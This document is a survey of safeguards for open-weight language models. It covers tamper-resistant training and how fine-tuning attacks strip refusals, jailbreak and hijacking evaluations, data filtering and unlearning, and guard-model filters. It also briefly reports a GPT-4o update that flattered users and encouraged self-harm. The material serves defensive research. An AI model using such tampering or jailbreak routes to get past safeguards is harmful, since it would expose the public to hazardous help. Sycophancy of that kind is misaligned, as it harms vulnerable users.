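Refusals can also weaken by accident. A small firm might fine-tune a model on its customer emails to teach it the house style, and end up with a model that refuses less often than before. Qi and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an average user will accidentally weaken the safeguards from whether any attacker at all can remove them. Most work on tamper resistance concerns the second problem, which is harder.

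### Rehearsing the attack before release

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known attempt at a solution, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer attacks its own model hundreds of times during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks stop working. TAR is meant to resist attackers who have full access to the weights but a limited computing budget, since someone who could afford to train a model from scratch would not need to tamper with this one.

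Most of the experiments tried to keep a model ignorant of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a smaller set tried to preserve refusals. In both cases the developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning (training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model). TAR then repeats the following loop, 750 times in the knowledge experiments:

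1. Start from the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps on the restricted material, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure, at several points along the way, how much of the restricted ability the attack has recovered.
3. Work out how the weights from before the attack should change so that the attack would have gone worse.
4. Work out how those same weights should change to keep the model's ordinary abilities.
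5. Discard the attacked weights, make both changes to the original ones and start again. This is the outer loop.

Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λₜ · E[Lₜ(attack(θ))] + λᵣ · Lᵣ(θ)

- θ is the set of weights that the developer will release.
- attack(θ) is what those weights become after a simulated attack.
- E is the average over the attacks used in training.
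- Lₜ is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked model still performs badly on the restricted material.
- Lᵣ is the retain loss. It is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well.
- λₜ and λᵣ are fixed numbers that set how much each goal counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

The retain loss has two parts:

Lᵣ(θ) = E[L(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

Here x is a piece of ordinary text, E is now the average over such texts, and L is the model's error in predicting x token by token. h is the set of numbers that pass between the network's layers as it reads x, and θ₀ is the weights after the ordinary safeguard but before the outer loop began. The second part penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from how it did with weights θ₀, even if its predictions are still good.

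For hazardous text, Tamirisa and colleagues chose an Lₜ that is low when the attacked model's entropy is high. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. If it is still at its maximum after the attack, the model is guessing at random, and the attacker has gained nothing at any point in the attack. This worked better than maximizing the attacker's own loss, which rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would have recovered. For refusals, they used a different loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

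Step 3 also needs a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights, works out which change would make the attacked model worse, and applies that change to the original model. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers normally want a starting point from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find one that makes a particular subject hard to learn.

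### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The 2024 version of the paper reported resistance to 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. In the version published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to hundreds of steps and assumed an attacker's budget of 500 steps, down from between 1,000 and 5,000.

Outside testing explains much of the change. Qi and colleagues used the original code to run three of the original attacks on the public TAR model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, and found that changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. They found the same weakness in RepNoise, another defence. Its developers had reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 of them, but in some settings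 the worst of five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as a model without the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues then found two mistakes in their work. A fault in the software that shuffled the data had overridden their choice of random seed, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. After they fixed this, nearly all attacks still failed consistently for 500 steps, but the outcome at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the examples. The second mistake was that the ordinary text meant to preserve general ability contained a good deal of the restricted material. This left a weakness that prompts alone could exploit, which disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

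The corrected results are still much better than the other methods' results in the main comparison. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%. The questions tested expert knowledge related to each hazard, not the hazardous instructions themselves.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
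| Hazard-related score, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best of four other methods, average after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The averages overstate how well the defence works, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works. Of the 26 attacks on the biology model, 18 left its score at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, no attack raised the score above 38%.

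TAR also lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, which affects every user of the model, including the great majority who would never have misused it. People who customise the model face a further risk. When TAR defeats an attack, the attacked model also becomes bad at ordinary subjects. This is useful against an attacker, but an honest researcher whose training data includes some restricted biology could also end up with a broken model. Fine-tuning on unrelated material is safer. Training the biology-restricted model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

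TAR made refusals only slightly harder to remove. After five tampering attacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 63.9% of the time on the TAR version. The TAR version's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals may be harder to preserve than gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model trained to refuse still contains the information the attacker wants.

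### Testing defences on equal terms

Developers of defences tend to choose the attacks they test against, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to test models under the same conditions. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and searched for the most damaging settings for each attack on each model.

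*TamperBench* measures safety with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harm. An AI judge checks whether the model refused a harmful request and, if it answered, how specific and convincing the answer was. The benchmark measures usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. The main results count only attacks that lower the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer answer well is of little use to a criminal. Without this limit, the most harmful version of one model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

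The tampering worked on every model. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was between 0.82 and 0.85. Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference. After tampering, models with this training were generally slightly less harmful than those without it in the Qwen3 family, but usually slightly more harmful in the Llama 3 family. In a preliminary test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

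The first version of *TamperBench*, in February 2026, named a method called Triplet as a leading defence, and the paper's ICLR 2026 summary said Triplet was often the best at resisting tampering while preserving the model's abilities. A later version that year no longer singles out Triplet and concludes that current defences of this type largely fail when attackers search for good settings.

TAR did best on worst-case harm in that later version, where the public TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without the defence. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it often ignored the requested answer format. The testers then applied seven defences to three models themselves, using each defence's recommended settings. TAR cut average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the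 other two. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more.

The testers also tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with very little harmful data. After they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, harmfulness under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on one of the Llama models. The full-strength attack still overcame the tuned defences, so such defences may be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against deliberate attacks.

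These results all concern attackers who rely mostly on retraining the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning still broke easily under tampering that requires fewer resources and no training.

### What refusals still do when nobody removes them

For an ordinary user, the relevant test is how a model behaves as downloaded. A recent example is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, an American evaluator, which ran the open-weight model on its own servers with its trained refusals intact.

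GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The evaluators also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one. With that jailbreak, the model still refused most requests. Its answers tended to contain fewer relevant details than without the jailbreak, so people who use a public jailbreak may get worse answers.

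GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious framing. Such requests could come from either a programmer or a thief. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

Training can also help protect the user from outside attackers. CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none made it act against its user. Some attacks succeeded when an automated system tailored them to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these tailored attacks than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models.

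CAISI concludes that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well refusals resist clever prompts. Its test results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, which is a lower bound on what someone could do by altering the model.

For ordinary users, refusal training is still worth having. It works on every unmodified copy from the first prompt, including copies on machines where nobody has installed a filter. It can stop a person from acting on an impulse and deter someone with bad intentions but little patience. Its main weakness for these users is that they may download an altered copy, or weaken their own, without realising they have lost this protection.

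### Stating robustness as a cost

An attacker can undo any safeguard in the weights with enough fine-tuning, so it is more useful to test how much effort removal takes than whether it is possible.

Researchers usually measure attacks in training steps, but the cost of a step depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step and the hardware. Casper and colleagues say the best defences last several hundred steps when outsiders test them, and warn that even an attack of several thousand steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They list tokens, computing power and human effort as other possible measures. Finding suitable training data may add to the cost, though nobody has established by how much.

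Qi and colleagues point to how testers certify household safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the attacker, tools and time, a buyer can decide whether the safe is secure enough for what they plan to keep inside. A similar rating for a model could specify the attacker's skill, hardware, data and number of attempts, along with how much of the model's ability survives the attack.

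The number of attempts matters because results vary so much from run to run. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and has a one in five chance of working. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs five on average, for an expected cost of $100. A developer who ran the same attack once would have an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and might then report that the model had passed.

Any such figure will also go out of date. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a capable AI model can help with the engineering needed to get around a safeguard. A safeguard that took an expert a week to remove in 2024 might take a beginner with a coding agent an afternoon in 2026.

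Difficulty also protects a model less than it protects a safe. Every burglar has to break into a safe afresh, but once one person has removed a model's refusals, everyone else can download the altered copy. The rating therefore describes the effort required of the first attacker, and later ones may need almost none. An attacker can also avoid that effort by choosing a different model, if a capable enough one was released without serious safeguards.

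Raising the cost of tampering can still delay the first altered copy, and it may deter people who would have tampered with a model on a whim. It is doubtful that adding a few hundred dollars to an attacker's costs justifies a ten-point loss in general knowledge. Developers have a better case for a defence that affects ordinary users little, or for leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that an attacker has less to recover.

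### Who operates the control

Until release, the developer operates this control. It decides what the model should refuse, trains it to do so and chooses whether to publish the weights. After release, the control has no operator. Each owner can change their own copy, but nobody can strengthen, correct or withdraw the refusals in every copy.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later and people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model, but it could not make users switch to it.

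Mistakes in an open-weight model are therefore worth finding before release, and the tests should include tampering because some users will try it. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

Developers can also give up control more gradually. They might offer a model through their own servers first, watch how people use it and improve its refusals before they publish the weights. Or they might use split deployment, in which part of the network runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The developer can still cut off access, but the user has to stay connected, and exchanging data for every token slows the model down. Attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how large it must be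 in a frontier model to make that difficult.

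## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to build a model that never had it. Neither model gives a useful answer when asked how to make a virus spread more easily. But an attacker only has to get past the refusal to extract the answer from the first model, and would have to train the second model on the subject.

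Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model prevents a thief from getting it by posing as a programmer. However, the model also can't help real programmers who need that knowledge, and it may make up an answer that looks right.

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in two ways. Filtering removes the relevant documents from the training data before training starts. Unlearning is an attempt to erase the knowledge after the model has learned it. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This favours filtering, but applying it properly to a finished model requires training the model again from the beginning.

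### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack expert biology knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, which stood in for the dangerous material.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. More than 90% of the documents searched contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked whether the rest covered the subject or only used some of its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

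Training began with 500 billion tokens of general web text and ended with 50 billion tokens that included more scientific and instructional material. A strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A more lenient version used the classifier in the second phase and removed only 4.96% of documents there. The classifier cleared almost half of what the blocklist had flagged, so a keyword search alone probably discards a lot of harmless science. Even a good classifier has to keep or drop a whole document when only one passage is a problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead filters individual tokens, which keeps the rest of the document.

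O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, well above chance, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the 868 questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though an unlearning method called circuit breaking lowered the score slightly further.

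The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. This is much better than TAR, which lowered general knowledge scores by about ten points.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The filtered models withstood deliberate retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training did. O'Brien and colleagues also trained each model further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models it had protected regained their knowledge of those threats. The filtered models' scores did not improve, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than hidden.

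Even ten thousand training steps cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, but add that nobody knows how good the attacker's data would have to be.

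Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment shows that leaving data out gives little protection when that data is easy to find. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and left out viral proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins hardly changed. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80, because public databases contain the missing sequences. The loss also varied widely between viruses. A single family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences.

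Filtering out dangerous knowledge does little if anyone can download it elsewhere, so filtering protects best when the knowledge is hard to find.

### When the knowledge arrives in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

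O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give the model a search tool could use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is a fact in one abstract, but less so when an agent can find twenty papers and work out how they fit together, which is much of what an expert would contribute. That case still requires controls that work regardless of where the knowledge came from, such as screening gene-synthesis orders.

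O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote biology text to be incorrect and mixed it into the second phase of training, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot used filtering against a different kind of danger in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recounts that the company saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and learns from its results. It removed both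 before the open release. It kept the general coding work, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts by giving each model a program's source code and a short hint, and asking it to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

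Leaving out the security material doubled K3's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still raised the released model's score by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 if the material had been included, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

However, this was not a full test of filtering. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, meaning Moonshot continued training an existing model. Whatever K3 had already learned about security stayed in the weights. A developer who filtered from the start might get a larger drop, though probably not one as complete as in "Deep Ignorance".

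Hacking skills are hard to leave out of a model because they overlap with ordinary programming. By contrast, the result of a particular virus experiment appears in only a few documents, and a model can't work it out from the rest of biology. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read code closely, predict what the program will do with unexpected input, test that prediction and correct it when it fails. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs. If a developer removed everything that teaches these skills, the model wouldn't be able to program.

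The protein experiment gives some evidence that abilities can spread from permitted data to a forbidden subject. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins still showed about a third of that improvement.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing a few documents can't prevent a propensity because it doesn't depend on precise information. Hacking requires some precise information and a great deal of general skill, so it probably falls between knowledge and propensity. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management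 Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but warns that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is attractive because it works on a finished model. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals for text about the unwanted subject and leaves them mostly unchanged for other text. Circuit breaking also scrambles how the model processes harmful text.

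Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared RMU with filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They also tested a method of their own, suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the training program takes one step on medical documents that makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

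| Method | Rise in error on medical questions before retraining | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Before retraining, the model that had gone through unlearning showed the least dangerous knowledge of the four. But restoring that knowledge took only about 50% more text than it did for the model with filtering alone. A developer who tested the models only before retraining would have picked the wrong method.

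Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone, compared with 3 times in the smallest models, so suppression may work better as models grow. It also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep. The protection is still small, since undoing filtering took 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, and undoing suppression took 2.09 million, about twenty novels. These amounts are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", because a model may learn to predict medical papers long before it can answer expert questions about them.

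Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, proposed a way to compare defences throughout an attack instead of only at the end. If one model holds out for 400 steps and another fails at step 50, a test of the final state may rate them equally. TamperTest retrains a model on biology for 500 steps and pauses every 100 to give it two kinds of test. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score at step t is their product:

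TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, adds up this score over the whole attack, which lasts T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values are all below 1, so they are in effect averages. A model that gets 60% of the hazard questions wrong and 60% of the general questions right throughout would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Because the two rates are multiplied, a model that does badly on both sets of questions gets a low score.

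Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences:

| Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

The two highest scores went to models with no added defence. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal signals, scored highest of the three defences. But it beat the undefended Llama by only 0.005, and adjusting one attack setting changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also a newer version of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the defence contributed. The TAR model came last of all eleven because its general ability collapsed.

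Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini did well because Microsoft trained it largely on high-quality synthetic text, which might act like a filter, but they did not test this. TRI also rises with general ability, so a capable model with ordinary knowledge of biology can rank above a weaker model with less. A high TRI therefore doesn't prove that dangerous knowledge is absent.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

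A third approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but controls where in the network the knowledge ends up. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it into a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of an ordinary network. The output of each such layer is

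h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the signal entering the layer, E₁ is the core, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the program switches on the virology module and updates it every time, but updates the core only some of the time. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in that module, which a developer can delete before publishing the weights.

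Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module produced nearly the same result as filtering its subject out of the training data. Deletion also resisted retraining much better than unlearning did, though Roland and colleagues assumed an attacker with only about half a million tokens of text. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering.

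GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing, which matters because no developer can label everything on the web correctly. With half of the training data unlabelled, the model without the relevant module predicted forbidden text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model predicted it as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of the information about that subject in the unlabelled documents.

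The cybersecurity result is limited evidence about hacking ability, because the test measured how well the model predicted security research papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

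### Who loses the knowledge

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model takes it away from defenders and researchers as well as attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. A hospital that checks its own systems with Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weakened tool as an attacker. Roland and colleagues point out that, in biology, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons.

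Researchers can recover some of what a model loses through filtering by giving it their own papers. Attackers can supply missing knowledge the same way, but the method works better for people who already have the documents and understand them.

On its own servers, a developer can offer the full model to approved users and a reduced one to everyone else, and GRAM would make this cheaper. With published weights, the developer makes the choice once for every user. A vaccine laboratory that must work offline gets the same file as an anonymous downloader, and the developer can't fix a poorly chosen filter in copies that people already have.

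Other developers may also keep the knowledge that one developer leaves out. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, so an attacker could avoid Moonshot's cuts by downloading a different model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

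The case for filtering is strong for narrow and scarce biological knowledge, because filtering takes few resources and ordinary users barely notice it. For hacking, Moonshot's figures suggest a modest benefit, partly offset because the model also becomes less useful to defenders. Maier proposes that other developers publish the same comparison of models trained with and without the removed data, which would show whether a more thorough filter works better.

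## Filters and permission checks in the software that runs the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every user gets the same refusals and the same gaps in the model's knowledge. The software that runs the model can apply different rules on different machines. A school can block sexual content that a novelist allows, and both can change their rules whenever they like. But the owner of a machine can also turn a check off.

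### From prompt to output

Most people who run a model at home probably use llama.cpp, often without knowing it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes this open-source program as the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and almost every other tool for local inference. LM Studio gives the user a chat window, while Ollama and llama.cpp's own server let other programs send requests to the model.

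Suppose someone types a question into an app that uses Ollama:

1. The app sends the question to the runtime, along with earlier messages and any standing instructions from the app's developer.
2. The runtime arranges these with a chat template, a pattern that marks who wrote each message. Without a template, according to vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server*, the manual of another runtime, every chat request fails.
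3. The runtime splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights, which give a probability for every possible next token.
4. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.
5. It turns the tokens back into words and returns them to the app. If the app has offered the model tools, the reply may contain a tool call, a structured request such as opening a file, which the app then carries out.

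A filter can check the question before step 2, the answer as it is generated in step 4, or the finished text in step 5. For an agent, the most useful place for a filter is between the tool call and the app acting on it. The runtime can also restrict which tokens it picks. *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints* by mvysny mentions that llama.cpp accepts a grammar, a set of rules for the form of the output. An app that needs only a date can use a grammar to rule out everything else.

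### What the popular runtimes switch on

The popular runtimes appear to leave filtering to the developers who build on them. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight guard models. Ollama (*OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and LM Studio (*OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) both offered them as separate downloads, and LM Studio expected developers to call the models from their own code.

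App developers can add a check in the same way. *Content moderation*, part of the manual for the Koog programming toolkit, shows how to use Ollama to check a prompt with Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model. Redpanda's *ollama_moderation* describes a component that runs the same kind of check on answers. The QAnswer platform includes a Llama Guard 3 filter for both prompts and answers, but QAnswer's *LLM Guardrails* lists it as disabled by default.

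Without a filter, only the model's trained refusals remain, and these vary by model and request. In May 2025 Sokhansanj asked several models for a social media post falsely claiming that the date of the 2024 American election had moved. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini refused, while Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3, running on a laptop, complied, some with a warning. The laptop ran different models from the cloud services, so differences in training could also explain the result, which Sokhansanj attributed to running models locally. The same local models refused to urge a violent revolution in China, except for a copy altered to remove its safeguards.

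Ollama has one protective default. TechInformed reports that it accepts connections only from the same machine unless someone changes a setting. Many people change it. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 Ollama machines in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly half could call tools, so a stranger might be able to use those as well as the model. Some owners may only have wanted to reach their home computer from a phone, and may not have realised that the change also let strangers in.

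### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model applies a policy that states what to block. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that receives this policy with each piece of content. The app developer writes the policy in ordinary language and can reword a rule without retraining the model. Older classifiers instead infer the policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

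The input is a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. Some guards reason in words and then give a verdict, while others produce numbers. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small guards that give seven scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm, such as self-harm or sexual content. Each score has a threshold, and the guard flags the text if

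sₖ ≥ tₖ for at least one category k,

where sₖ is the score for that category and tₖ its threshold, 0.5 by default.

A teenager's message might score 0.62 for self-harm and less than 0.1 for every other category. With the default threshold, the guard returns "unsafe" with the self-harm code and the score. The app then decides whether to block the request, show a helpline beside the answer or alert a parent. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.7, the message would have passed.

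Choosing a good threshold requires both harmful and harmless examples. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left their thresholds at 0.5 because the data they could have used for tuning contained only harmful prompts. Tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds, since there were no harmless prompts on which to measure false alarms.

### How often guards are right

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared their guards with Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. They measured delay on an ordinary six-core desktop processor without a graphics card.

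| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| Small text classifier | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The 0.5-billion-parameter guard did nearly as well as the model that labelled its training data, which is sixteen times its size. The delay shown for the smaller guard comes from a compressed version that was somewhat worse at identifying the type of harm. All three guards let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

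The guard models did worst on harmful advice, which includes bad medical, legal and financial advice. Even Llama Guard 3 8B put only about 14% of these prompts in that category. This is a serious gap for ordinary users who ask about drug doses. A guard that checks only the prompt cannot catch a wrong dose, because the question may be harmless and the mistake appears in the answer.

Newer guards score higher than the Llama Guard models. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful text or blocks harmless text. On prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8, the larger Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5, and the 8-billion-parameter RealGuard scored 82.8. Larger guards don't always score higher. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that scored within 1.4 points of the best of the much larger guards it was compared with.

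Guards that read a custom policy are convenient and flexible, but less reliable than they may seem. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each guard had to judge the same text under several policies at once and counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The larger model did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform both.

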